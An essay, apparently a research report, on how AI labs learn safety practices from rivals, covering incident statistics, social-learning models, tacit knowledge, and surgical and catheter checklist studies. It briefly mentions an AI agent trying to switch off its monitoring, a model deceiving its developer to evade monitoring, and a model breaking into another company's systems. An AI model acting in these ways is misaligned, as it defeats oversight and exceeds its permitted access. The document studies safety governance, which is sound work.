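Even this calculation is optimistic, because it assumes that the labs are alike apart from the practice, that the risk stays the same from year to year, that one incident does not make another more likely, and that the researcher hears about every incident. If the labs that adopt the practice also have the most dangerous models, the comparison will mislead her however long she waits.

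A lab watching a single rival learns very little from years without an incident. Suppose the lab initially thinks a safety practice is equally likely to halve the risk or to do nothing. By Bayes' rule, if a rival uses the practice for five years without an incident, the chance that it works rises from 50% to 51%. One incident would instead lower that chance to 33%, and returning it to 50% would then take about 68 years without another. A good practice could therefore lose its reputation because one early adopter was unlucky.

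The sociologist Everett Rogers used the term "preventive innovation" for something people do now to avoid an unwanted event later. In *Diffusion of preventive innovations* (2002), he argues that such innovations spread slowly, partly because the reward is delayed. *Healthy Food as a New Technology* adds that the reward may never come. *The diffusion of innovations perspective* (2010) gives burglar alarms and flood insurance as examples. A homeowner who has never had a burglary can't tell whether the alarm made any difference.

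Most research on preventive innovations concerns health. *Recognizing the preventive quality in the adoption of innovations* found only a handful of studies on other subjects, including one on information security, so applying the idea to AI labs is an inference. The idea probably fits some safety practices better than others. Protecting model weights from theft has no visible benefit in a year when nobody tries to steal them, whereas red-teaming can benefit a lab the same week by finding a flaw in a model it is about to release.

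One way to shorten the wait is to count near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. An example would be an AI agent that tries to switch off its monitoring and fails. If the practice also halves the number of near misses, the researcher needs far less data:

| What she counts | Events per lab-year, without and with the practice | Lab-years in each group | Time with twelve labs |
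|---|---|---|---|
| Serious incidents | 0.02 and 0.01 | 2,300 | 385 years |
| Near misses, if 10 times as common | 0.2 and 0.1 | 235 | 39 years |
| Near misses, if 100 times as common | 2 and 1 | 24 | 4 years |

The calculation for near misses counts every event, since a lab can have several in a year.

Counting near misses shows whether a practice prevents serious incidents only if the two have similar causes. A practice might stop many small slips and do nothing about the rare failure that matters most. It might also make staff more alert, so they report more of the near misses that occur. If it halves the number of near misses but doubles the share that staff report, the reported count stays the same and the practice appears useless.

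### Seeing results without seeing methods

The buyers in Arthur and Lane's model ask earlier buyers which product they have and how well it works. In Wolitzky's *Learning from Others' Outcomes* (2018), each newcomer sees whether people in a random sample of her predecessors succeeded, but not what they did. She then chooses between an established method with a known success rate and a new one whose success rate is uncertain.

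Wolitzky's main example is fertiliser. Suppose 10% of maize crops fail when farmers use a full teaspoon per plant. With half a teaspoon, 20% fail if the local soil suits the smaller dose and 30% if it doesn't. The smaller dose saves enough money to justify a rise in failures from 10% to 20%, but not to 30%. Farmers can see their neighbours' harvests but not how much fertiliser they used, and nobody knows which kind of soil the district has.

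At first the farmers know little, and Wolitzky assumes that their initial beliefs favour the cheaper method, half a teaspoon, so they try it on both suitable and unsuitable soil. Harvests are then better where it works, so a neighbour's good harvest is evidence for it. If every farmer made the right choice, a good harvest would instead be evidence against it, because 20% of crops would fail on suitable soil, where everyone would use half a teaspoon, and only 10% on unsuitable soil, where everyone would use a full one.

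To get from one situation to the other, the district would have to pass through a point where crops fail equally often on both kinds of soil. At that point newcomers can't learn anything about the soil from their neighbours' harvests, so they rely on their initial beliefs and choose half a teaspoon, which moves the district back toward where it started. With large samples, the district settles near that point. For example, all farmers might use half a teaspoon if the soil is suitable, while half of them wrongly do so if it is not. The failure rate is 20% in both cases, and neither more time nor more neighbours would help.

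Wolitzky calls a method that saves money but gives somewhat worse results a cost-saving innovation. An outcome-improving innovation, such as a more expensive maize variety that may yield more, differs because a good harvest always counts in its favour. With enough time and large enough samples, farmers make the right choice about it.

Dropping a slow safety test would be a cost-saving innovation in this sense, though the link to AI is an inference. Wolitzky's closest example is going without a vaccine. In an extreme version, the vaccine always works, and skipping it is either almost harmless or almost always disastrous. Each newcomer looks at five people and skips the vaccine only if all five are healthy. If skipping is disastrous, about 25% of people still end up doing it, and about 6% do even when each newcomer looks at 50 people. Vaccinated people stay healthy, and their good health persuades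 others to skip the vaccine. Similarly, a lab may see several rivals with clean records and conclude that a test is unnecessary, when those rivals avoided trouble by running it.

Adding a new test should be easier to learn about because it is an outcome-improving innovation. But this advantage depends on large samples, which no lab has because there are so few labs and serious incidents.

Wolitzky finds that publishing early test results for a cost-saving method may not help in the long run, because it changes only what people believe at the start. Publishing how many people use the method is more promising, since that number depends on whether the method works. News about what others use can strengthen an undeserved lead, as described earlier, but Wolitzky's newcomers know how many people would use the method if it worked and how many if it did not. Real labs don't know this, so Wolitzky's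 other suggestion, letting each newcomer test the method before choosing, would be more useful to them.

### Two ways for results to become ambiguous

*Sequential Social Learning from Outcomes* (Danenberg and Wolitzky, 2026) studies people who act one at a time. Each person has some private evidence and sees the results of everyone who went before, but not their actions. The paper identifies two situations in which results stop being informative.

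They call one of these match confounding. It can occur when success depends on whether a choice suits the circumstances. Suppose that one of two tests, invented scenarios or replayed conversations, is better at catching deception in the latest models, and nobody is sure which. A lab's release goes well 75% of the time if it used the better test and 25% of the time if it used the other. (These are the success rates in one of Danenberg and Wolitzky's examples, but the AI setting is invented.) The public record so far favours neither test, so each lab relies on its own private trials, which point to the better one 70% of the time. The chance of a good release is then

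0.7 × 75% + 0.3 × 25% = 60%,

whichever test is better. A successful release tells other labs that this lab probably chose well, but not what it chose.

The other situation, oppositional confounding, can occur when people respond to a greater danger by taking more precautions. Danenberg and Wolitzky illustrate it with parents who see how many children fall ill but not how many are vaccinated. One of their numerical examples fits this story. If the disease is highly infectious, 90% of unvaccinated children and 20% of vaccinated ones fall ill. If it is less infectious, the figures are 80% and 10%. Suppose private evidence leads 57% of parents to vaccinate in the first case and 43% in the second. Half of all children then fall ill in both cases, so a parent can't tell how infectious the disease is. Similarly, if new AI models become more dangerous and labs quietly strengthen their safeguards,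 the number of incidents may not change. A newcomer might then conclude that the models are no more dangerous than before and that the old safeguards are enough.

Better private evidence can make both problems worse. When private evidence is weak, labs mostly follow the public record, so later labs can work out what they did and learn from the results. When it is strong, labs act on information that others lack, and their results are harder to interpret. In the example with two tests, labs whose private trials are right 55% of the time will almost always find the better test eventually by watching one another. Above a threshold of about 60%, this can fail, and labs whose trials are right 70% of the time can get stuck choosing correctly only 70% of the time.

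In Wolitzky's earlier model, good private evidence helps people learn. Newcomers see an unordered sample from a very large population and cannot reconstruct what each person did, so private evidence helps by getting the population close to the right choices from the start. Labs are closer to the 2026 model because they release AI models one after another and can all read the same public history. They also have plenty of private evidence from their own tests, and the 2026 model predicts trouble under that condition.

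But labs have two advantages over the people in the model. They publish some of what they do, and their results are more detailed than success or failure. Danenberg and Wolitzky point out that learning almost always succeeds when there are more than two possible results, because the record becomes uninformative only if the chances of all of them coincide. But the extra detail has to be evidence about the cause. A list of symptoms does not help if all of them show only that a child has measles. An account of how a failure got past a particular safeguard is therefore more useful to other labs than one more entry in a count.

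### Good safeguards, luck or silence

A year without reported incidents at a rival lab may reflect good safeguards, luck or a failure to disclose. With the invented figures above, 98% of labs without the practice would still have no incident in a given year. A lab with a 2% yearly risk that discloses half of its incidents would report as many, on average, as a lab with a 1% risk that discloses all of them.

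A lab may not disclose everything it learns from its own incidents. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), developers can collect comprehensive data on incidents involving their own systems but have poor incentives to share some of their findings. Public databases supply only some of the missing information. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which analyses 1,901 AI incidents, notes that these databases depend on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and over-represent large English-speaking companies. It links more incidents to OpenAI than to any company that files reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, apart from Alphabet. That count may reflect how many people use OpenAI's products and how closely journalists follow the company as much as it reflects the company's safety practices.

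### Failures that disappear

Failures can also drop out of the record when the organisations that suffered them close. Suppose cautious firms always earn 1, while risky firms are equally likely to earn 3 or lose 1. Both kinds earn 1 on average. But if every firm that loses money closes, the remaining risky firms all earned 3, so taking risks looks three times as profitable as caution.

Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, calls this the undersampling of failure. *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* argues that risky practices can look good among surviving firms even if they don't affect average performance. Books and the business press worsen the bias by focusing on successful companies. Krakovsky (2004) reports that Denrell got the idea at a seminar on people who had founded several companies. The speaker praised the founders' persistence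 and their ability to win over sceptics, and Denrell realised that a person would need the same qualities to fail spectacularly.

The simplest form of the bias is probably weak among frontier labs, because a lab seldom closes after an incident. OpenAI kept operating after one of its models broke into Hugging Face's systems, and its rivals could read about the breach. In the example, the risky firms' average would return to 1 if all the losing firms remained visible, and would be about 1.7 if half of them disappeared.

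Among labs, failures are more often missing from the record because the lab never publishes the incident. Some are also missing because they haven't happened yet. If all twelve labs take the same shortcut, and it gives each an independent 1% chance of catastrophe per year, there is a 55% chance that none of them has one in five years. Until one does, the shortcut appears harmless.

Commercial pressure could create a similar bias. If a lab tested its models so slowly that it fell behind and closed, the remaining labs would be those that had tested less, and observers might conclude from their success that thorough testing is unnecessary. Even when people know about both successes and failures, they may judge them unfairly. According to Krakovsky, Denrell found that people tend to call a decision visionary if it turns out well and reckless if it turns out badly, even when the behaviour was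 essentially the same.

### Records that would make comparison possible

*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) notes that the Basel II banking rules treat near misses as information for managing risk, and that international aviation rules require investigators to examine them without assigning blame. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) found no widely adopted system for tracking near misses in AI.

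The law only partly covers events that harm nobody. The EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires actual harm. Under California's SB 53, developers must also report some events that harm nobody to the state within 15 days. One example is a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk.

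The number of incidents a company records also depends on how hard it looks for them. Yan and colleagues, cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that people rather than automated monitors reported 38% of the incidents in generative AI cloud services. A company that made it easier for users to complain might therefore record more incidents and appear to have become less safe.

A count also means little without a measure of how much people use the systems. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with self-driving cars. California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and to state each year how many miles the cars have driven. The paper compared these reports with the AI Incident Database, which relies on media coverage. The database recorded at most four incidents a month, while companies reported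 as many as 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, where 1 is a perfect match. Allowing for reporting delays raised it to 0.20, which was still not statistically significant.

The number of incidents in the database stayed roughly flat between late 2020 and late 2024, while the number per million miles appeared to fall. The fall could be due to chance, but nobody could have looked for a fall in the rate without mileage data. AI models have no obvious equivalent of a mile. Labs might count conversations for a chatbot and hours of work for an agent, but an hour spent on a company's payment system carries more risk than an hour spent on a summary.

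Other labs also need to know which safeguards were in place. Sidhu and colleagues recommend keeping records of how people used a system, what any agents did, how their permissions changed, and which safeguards and approvals the company documented. Such records could help investigators explain a single incident, but to judge whether a safeguard works, investigators would also need to know which labs use it and have had no incident. Suppose that labs running a certain test account for 90% of all use and eight of ten incidents. Relative to use, their incident rate is less than half that of the other labs, but the incident count alone would make the test look useless or even harmful.

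## Which safety knowledge cannot be learned by watching?

A lab could read complete records of its rivals' incidents and safeguards and still be unable to make the same safeguards work, because the people who run them know things they have never written down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell." MacKenzie and Spinardi, in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* (1995), give the example of riding a bicycle. Most people who can ride cannot explain how they do it, and nobody teaches a child to ride by handing over a long list of instructions.

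The sociologist Harry Collins later divided tacit knowledge into three kinds:

- *Relational* tacit knowledge is what people could explain but don't, perhaps because they assume that everyone knows it or because they would rather keep it to themselves. An engineer who draws a circuit diagram may not mention how close together the parts have to be.
- *Somatic* tacit knowledge comes from practice and is hard to put into words, like keeping one's balance on a bicycle.
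- *Collective* tacit knowledge belongs to a group. Someone who cycles through city traffic has to know what drivers there expect and which rules people bend, and this differs from city to city.

People can put relational knowledge into words when asked the right question. Learning somatic knowledge takes practice, and learning collective knowledge takes time among the people who share it. In a review of Collins's 2010 book on the subject, Taber explains that Collins locates collective knowledge in society and compares individuals to parasites that feed on it.

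### Seven laboratories and one laser

Collins developed these ideas from a study of physicists, *The TEA Set* (1974), which followed the spread of a gas laser that worked at atmospheric pressure. The laser was hard to build because electricity passing through gas at that pressure tends to collapse into a spark instead of spreading evenly. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and kept it secret until 1970. In the summer of 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. The equipment cost no more than about £2,000, and anyone who had built the simplest version before could make another in a few days.

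Nobody Collins spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff transfers. In a later conversation, published as Fetz and Collins, he called this "a very clean result" because the people whose lasers worked, unlike those whose lasers only looked right, had spent time with others whose lasers worked. The original paper is a little less tidy. Contact seems to have been necessary, but laboratories often failed after a first visit and had to go back or telephone again.

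Collins describes one of the obstacles in Physics Today's *Q&A*. The laser needed a large, heavy capacitor, and a physicist working from a circuit diagram, which was correct but didn't show distances, would naturally put it on the bench. The wire from there to the top electrode would be too long, and its inductance, which resists sudden changes in current, would stop the laser from working. A physicist who had visited a working laboratory would have built a metal frame to hold the capacitor next to the electrode.

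Even the successful laboratories did not know which features of their lasers mattered. One passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. A laboratory that tried to follow this advice found it impossible. A British laboratory had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape, and an American one had done so with lengths of aluminium banister rail. Collins estimates that sharing this news could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

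The laboratories shared little because most saw one another as competitors. None refused visitors outright, but some answered only the questions they were asked, and a visitor who doesn't know that the length of a wire matters will not ask about it. One scientist admitted to telling "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". The one generous British laboratory, a government defence establishment, was so far ahead that it had little to fear from the others.

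Collins did not claim that building the laser from documents was impossible. The same defence establishment and a French laboratory were no more than six months behind the Canadians in building a more advanced version, so independent invention could sometimes replace contact. A later article also gave more detail, including scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory set out to follow it but first telephoned its authors to check the measurements. The study covers a handful of laboratories, and the laser was still new, which is when know-how is likely to matter most.

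### Can know-how disappear?

If knowledge exists only in people, it can vanish when they leave. MacKenzie explores this possibility in a chapter of *Knowing Machines* on nuclear weapons, written with Spinardi. They interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories and compared their accounts with the history of several bomb programmes.

The physicists who planned the first atomic bomb expected the design to be easy. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the laboratory at Los Alamos because, once there was enough plutonium, putting a bomb together would be "easy and obvious". The first plan, in late 1942, had room for 43 people. Less than three years later the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on engineering problems the physicists had underestimated.

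Detailed documents did not make copying the atomic bomb much easier than inventing it. In June 1945 the spy Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a full description of the American design. Soviet physicists took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several of its scientists had worked on the original. This somewhat weakens the bomb as evidence that know-how spreads through personal contact, because Britain had the contact that Collins's laser builders needed. Both countries also had to produce their own plutonium, so missing know-how explains only part of the delay.

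According to MacKenzie and Spinardi, the United States had no more than a few dozen fully experienced nuclear weapons designers by the mid-1990s, and the number was falling. Their computer programs ran to as many as a million lines, but the designers insisted that the programs did not replace human judgement. If all the designers died without training successors, later engineers could still build a bomb, but they would have to reinvent much of it. MacKenzie and Spinardi add that this would be easier than the original invention, because the engineers would know that a bomb was possible and could draw on skills from civilian nuclear power.

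A loss of this kind has since occurred on a small scale. Fox News' *Nuclear warhead upgrade delayed, government labs forgot how to make parts* quotes a US Government Accountability Office report on Fogbank, a secret warhead material. The responsible agency had kept few records of how it made the material in the 1980s, and almost all the experts had since retired or left. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argues from the same report that poor planning and management had at least as much to do with the problems. Engineers eventually worked out how to make Fogbank again. Better records might have spared them some of that work, so at least part of what the agency lost was knowledge that people could have written down.

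AI labs could lose safety know-how in the same way. If the team that built a test leaves, the lab still has the code but may have nobody who can tell when a result looks wrong.

### Four reasons why a copy fails

The laser builders and bomb designers met four different obstacles, and AI labs plausibly face them all:

- **The knowledge is secret.** Some laser builders showed visitors only part of their equipment. Anthropic gives public safety, privacy, intellectual property and legal compliance as possible reasons for blacking out parts of its risk reports.
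- **The knowledge is unspoken.** Nobody hid the position of the capacitor, but nobody thought to mention it either. In the same way, a lab that saw only Petri's scores might not think to ask whether the invented characters had convincing names.
- **The practice depends on local conditions.** The more realistic version of Petri uses real code and real system prompts, and each lab has its own. A lab that copies the method still has to find materials that suit its own models.
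- **The practice is beyond the copier's skills.** The physicists at Los Alamos struggled with implosion, which compresses the bomb's core with explosives, until an expert in fluid dynamics, Geoffrey Taylor, arrived from Britain. A lab with full instructions for a biological risk test would similarly need people who understand biology.

Each obstacle needs a different remedy, and a law that makes labs publish more removes only the first. It can be hard to tell which obstacle caused a failure. One British group built what it believed was an exact copy of a working laser, but the copy failed, and the group gave up without finding the cause.

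### A competent stranger with all the documents

A thought experiment can help separate the safety practices that labs can copy from those they can't. An experienced engineer joins a lab where nobody has met the people who developed a certain practice at another lab. She receives all their documents and code. Can she get results as good as theirs?

If a skilled practitioner has complete written instructions for a safety practice and still cannot carry it out, the practice depends on unspoken knowledge or local conditions, because neither secrecy nor lack of skill can explain the failure.

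The US government ran a real version of this test in the 1960s. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes the Nth Country Experiment, in which a weapons laboratory asked three young physicists who knew nothing about nuclear weapons to design one from unclassified sources. They succeeded on paper, but if they had also needed to build the bomb, they would have faced the engineering problems that surprised Los Alamos. The answer therefore depends on what counts as success, and for a safety practice the aim should be to reduce harm or reveal a danger, not just to produce a score.

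The table applies the test to eight practices. The verdicts are judgements, and the last column shows how much each relies on inference.

| Practice | Would documents and code be enough? | Evidence from labs and evaluators | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a safety framework | Yes | Twelve companies published one within 18 months, and METR offers a template | Documented |
| Running a public test suite | Yes | xAI built its own audit on Petri's code and ran tests from Anthropic and OpenAI | Documented |
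| Blocking dangerous requests with classifiers | Mostly | Anthropic says some companies have built classifiers similar to its own | Copying documented; quality of the copies inferred |
| Judging transcripts | Partly | The UK AI Security Institute has helped to set out seven steps, but Petri's developers still had to interpret what they read | Steps documented; their limits inferred |
| Drawing out a model's full abilities | Probably not | Only seven of the twelve frameworks include an intention to avoid underestimating a model | Inference |
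| Deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold | No | Anthropic found its own thresholds far more ambiguous than it had expected | Difficulty documented at one lab; inferred for others |
| Keeping training signals clean | Probably not | No direct evidence | Inference |
| Giving safety staff the standing to delay a release | No | The median company scored zero for documenting an executive role responsible for risk | Inference |

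To find out how well a model can do a dangerous task, a tester has to give it the tools, instructions and number of attempts it needs to do its best. A low score can mean that the model is incapable or that the tester set up the test badly. The laser builders knew when to telephone for help, because a laser either works or doesn't. But a lab that copies a safety test badly may get a reassuring score and no sign that anything is wrong.

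Danger thresholds are harder to learn by watching, because the lab that wrote them may not know how to apply them. Anthropic's studies of biological risk were inconclusive and took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they ended. A visitor to Anthropic could not learn how to apply the thresholds, because Anthropic does not yet know how. The laser laboratories that gave misleading advice about electrodes were in a similar position.

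A lab can easily copy a rule for keeping training signals clean, which means that the rewards and penalties a model learns from encourage only the behaviour the lab intends. One such rule is never to grade the model's reasoning trace. To follow it, staff have to notice every route by which a grade could reach the trace, and those routes depend on how their own training system works.

The authority to delay a release comes closest to collective knowledge. A company can copy another's organisation chart and give its head of safety the same written powers, but whether managers give way when she objects depends on what everyone in the company expects to happen. NASA had a principle that managers must show a flight to be safe, but it did not help the engineers who objected to the *Challenger* launch.

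### When the stranger is an AI system

Machine-learning papers offer another way to measure how much documents leave out. *What Papers Don't Tell You* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PaperRepro, an AI agent that reads a paper and tries to write code that reproduces its results. Li, Wang and colleagues define tacit knowledge as the decisions that an agent cannot settle from the paper alone but could settle with three further resources, each corresponding to one of Collins's kinds.

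The agent, which runs on Claude Opus 4.5, first picks out the most relevant papers that the target paper cites and works out which of their code it can reuse, which it must adapt and what it has to write from scratch. It then runs its program, reads the errors, compares the results with the figures in the target paper and makes repairs. Finally, it applies practices learned from groups of similar papers. It keeps a practice only if it recurs in about half of a group and improves the results on a separate set of papers.

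Li and colleagues tested the PaperRepro agent on 40 recent papers about recommendation systems, time series and graph learning. They measured the performance gap between its code and the official code. If the official code scores 80 and the agent's scores 72, the gap is 10%. Code that doesn't run has a gap of 100%. PaperRepro's average gap was 10.04%, compared with 34.72% for the best earlier system and about 80% for a general-purpose coding agent. Its gap was smallest on long-term forecasting (3%) and largest on anomaly detection (25%).

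They also removed one stage at a time to see how much each contributed:

| Kind of knowledge | What the agent needs besides the paper | Gap without it, recommendation systems | Gap without it, time series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | The papers it cites and their code | 21.8% | 25.4% |
| Somatic | Errors and results from running its own code | 49.6% | 52.3% |
| Collective | Code and results from many similar papers | 36.9% | 38.7% |
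| Nothing removed | | 10.8% | 9.9% |

Much of what a paper leaves out is available elsewhere. More than 70% of the agent's first drafts in recommendation systems and time series came from the code of related papers. A lab with access to several rivals' code might recover more of an unfamiliar practice than it could from any single document.

But Li and colleagues' definition leaves out anything an agent could not recover from text, code and test runs. Their "collective" knowledge includes common training tricks and typical settings, which many programmers have already put into code. Collins used the term more broadly, for knowledge that people absorb by living in a community. The agent also had published results to aim at, and it did worst when it could not learn from running its own code. A lab that copies a test for deception has no published figure that its own model should match.

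### Can AI put expert judgement into words?

An expert's inability to explain a skill may matter less if an AI model can watch the expert and write the explanation. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (Cho, Funk and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea on maths tutors responding to children's mistakes.

Earlier researchers had interviewed four expert tutors and turned their answers into a three-step guide. Cho and colleagues instead gave GPT-4o a set of 320 tutoring conversations, each with a novice's and an expert's reply to the same mistake, and asked it to describe how the experts think. They then recruited people who had never tutored maths, gave most of them one of several guides, and compared their replies with the experts' on a ten-point scale.

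| Guide given to novices | Average distance behind the experts |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 points |
| Experts' own account | 0.43 points |
| GPT-4o's account, without conversations | 0.48 points |
| GPT-4o's account, from conversations | −0.09 points |

Novices who used the guide GPT-4o drew from conversations scored about as well as the experts, and about half a point better than novices who used the experts' own account. This advantage depended on GPT-4o having examples of experts at work, since the guide it wrote from general knowledge was no better than the experts' account.

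The improvement was mostly in tone. The guide's instructions were to begin by acknowledging the student's effort, and novices opened about 60% of their replies with a phrase like "Good try". They scored much higher for caring than novices with the experts' guide, but the difference in usefulness was too small to distinguish from chance. Half of the total score was for caring, so a novice could close much of the gap by being kinder without explaining the mistake any better.

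GPT-4o also scored the replies. Its ratings agreed fairly well with those of experienced tutors, though less well on usefulness than on caring, and the study did not measure whether students learned more. When GPT-4o wrote the replies itself in a separate test, those based on general tips from a college's tutoring website scored about as well overall but lower on usefulness. The study shows that AI can put into words something experts do and forget to mention, but it is weaker evidence that AI can extract the harder parts of their judgement.

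Published work may contain more expert judgement than one would expect. In *The Relic Condition*, Deng and Liu (2026) used the publications of two humanities and social science scholars to create two versions of an AI model, each reasoning as one of the scholars does. Senior academics judged the versions' peer reviews and advice to doctoral students to be up to professional standard, and rated both versions at or above the level of a senior lecturer. Deng and Liu describe this as proof that such copying is possible, not as a measure of how often it would work. The two scholars had also spent their careers setting out their reasoning in print, whereas much of a safety team's reasoning probably stays in meetings and private messages.

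Neither study addresses collective knowledge in Collins's sense, but a third comes closer. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 317 million human judgements of 2.8 million texts, including jokes, mathematical answers and academic papers, and compared how well two kinds of AI model could predict them. One worked from written criteria, which the researchers had refined until further changes made little difference. The other also learned directly from the texts and the judgements.

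For example, the researchers tried to predict which short stories Reddit readers would vote for. Given two stories, the model with written criteria ranked the more popular one higher 66.5% of the time, and the directly trained model did so 79.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. The written criteria therefore captured 16.5 of the directly trained model's 29.2 points above chance, or 57%. The share was at least 85% for code, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61% and 85% for humour, creative writing and peer review.

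The unexplained part tended to be larger when more people took part in a judgement, as Collins's idea of collective knowledge would predict, with a moderate correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. Spangher and colleagues claim only to have ruled out several other explanations for the gap, not to have measured tacit knowledge.

Their results also suggest that AI can learn a shared standard that nobody has managed to write down. I infer from this that a lab might train a model on its reviewers' verdicts and share the model instead of a guide, although the model would inherit the reviewers' blind spots. A written checklist carries a different risk. When Spangher and colleagues gave more weight to written criteria, their models lost some of the preferences that the criteria did not cover.

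Of the practices in the earlier table, judging transcripts seems the best candidate for this kind of help, because a lab can collect thousands of transcripts with its experts' verdicts. Decisions to delay a release are far rarer, and a lab may have no more than three examples of safety staff stopping a launch. In Cho and colleagues' study, guides based on only one to three conversations gave poor and unstable results. Even a complete record of stopped launches would not give another company's safety staff the authority to stop one.

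A lab that uses AI to write down its know-how doesn't have to share it. A rival could copy a written guide much more easily than a team's habits, which gives the lab a new reason to keep the guide secret.

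## What happens when a rule is copied without the know-how?

If safety work depends on unwritten skill, a rule should often do less good where people have copied only its text. Nobody has measured this at AI labs. But hospitals count deaths and infections, so researchers can compare a practice's results in its first trials with its results after other hospitals adopted it.

### A surgical checklist in eight hospitals, then in 101

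The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items and fits on one page. The operating team goes through it aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room. Among other things, they confirm who the patient is and which operation they are about to perform, and at the end they count the needles and sponges.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) tested the checklist in hospitals in eight cities, including Seattle, London, New Delhi and Ifakara in Tanzania. It compared 3,733 patients from before the hospitals introduced the checklist with 3,955 from afterwards. The death rate fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the complication rate from 11.0% to 7.0%.

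Ontario's hospitals adopted surgical checklists soon afterwards, and from 2010 the province made them report publicly how often they used one. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 operations. After adjustment for differences between patients, the death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%. Chance could explain both changes. The hospitals, meanwhile, reported using the checklist in nearly all operations.

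In an editorial called *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that many Ontario teams had probably not really used the surgical checklist. A nurse can tick every box on the form while the surgeon is still washing their hands. In the original trial, local leaders introduced the checklist with lectures and direct guidance over a week to a month. Even then, the share of patients who received all six of the basic safety steps that Haynes and colleagues tracked rose only from 34% to 57%.

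Conley and colleagues (2011) interviewed staff at five hospitals in Washington State for *Effective Surgical Safety Checklist Implementation*. The checklist took hold where the people introducing it explained why it mattered and showed staff how to use it. Where they did neither, staff grew frustrated and eventually abandoned the checklist, even though their hospital required it.

The US Veterans Health Administration taught surgical teams to hold briefings and challenge one another, using checklists as part of the method, and followed this with a year of coaching calls. *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily et al., 2010), a larger study, found that deaths fell by 18% at 74 hospitals that had received the training and by 7% at 34 that had not yet received it. The hospitals did not receive the training in random order, so the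 trained ones may have differed in other ways.

Another possible explanation for Ontario's disappointing result is that surgery there was already so safe that a small improvement would have been hard to detect. An improvement as large as the one in the original trial would still have been detectable. If Ontario's death rate had fallen by the same proportion, there would have been about 350 fewer deaths in the three months after adoption. The observed fall corresponds to about 64 fewer deaths, and chance alone would typically move the figure by about 40. The study therefore rules out anything close to a halving of deaths, but a reduction of up to about 20% remains possible.

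A low death rate may also mean that hospitals were already doing most of what is on the checklist, which would leave less room for improvement. The original trial somewhat supports this. In its four hospitals in richer countries, deaths fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, a change that could be due to chance, while in the other four they fell from 2.1% to 1.0%.

Three months may have been too short for teams to get used to the checklist, as Leape also argued. The first trial may also have exaggerated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, the staff knew researchers were watching, and the fall in deaths was based on roughly 56 deaths before the checklist and 32 after.

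### Catheter infections in Michigan and England

Patients in intensive care often have a catheter, a thin tube, in a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. Pronovost and colleagues (2006), in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, worked with 103 intensive care units, nearly all in Michigan, to get staff to take five precautions:

- Wash their hands.
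- Cover the patient with a full sterile drape and wear sterile clothing when inserting the catheter.
- Clean the skin with the antiseptic chlorhexidine.
- Avoid the groin if possible.
- Remove catheters that the patient no longer needs.

The mean infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. (A patient who has a catheter for ten days contributes ten catheter-days.)

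News reports often credited a simple checklist with Michigan's results. Bosk, Dixon-Woods and colleagues (2009), including Pronovost himself, disputed this in *Reality check for checklists*. Each unit also had a doctor and a nurse leading the work, nurses could stop a doctor who skipped a step, staff kept the supplies together on one cart, and every unit received regular reports of its own infection rate. In *Explaining Michigan* (2011), Dixon-Woods and colleagues added that units felt pressure to join because others had, and that staff came to see infections as preventable rather than an unavoidable part of intensive care. Pronovost also co-wrote that paper, and its explanation came after the result was known, so it is a plausible theory and not a test.

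England tried to repeat the success between 2009 and 2011 with a national programme called Matching Michigan. Groups of units started at different times, so researchers could see whether infections fell faster once a group had joined. *"Matching Michigan"* (Bion et al., 2013) reports data from 196 adult units and 19 children's units. In the adult units, the infection rate fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days, almost exactly the level Michigan had reached.

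The English programme may have had little to do with the fall in infection rates. Rates were already falling before units joined, and they did not fall faster afterwards. Infections that patients caught before reaching intensive care declined in parallel, though the programme did not target them. Bion and colleagues concluded that the improvement was probably part of a wider trend in English hospitals, which had already been through several infection-control campaigns.

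| Programme | Comparison | Outcome | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgical checklist, eight hospitals | Before and after | Deaths | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Surgical checklists, Ontario | Before and after | Deaths | 0.71% | 0.65% |
| Catheter programme, Michigan | Before and after | Infections per 1,000 catheter-days | 7.7 | 1.4 |
| Catheter programme, England (adults) | Groups joining at different times | Infections per 1,000 catheter-days | 3.7 | 1.48 |

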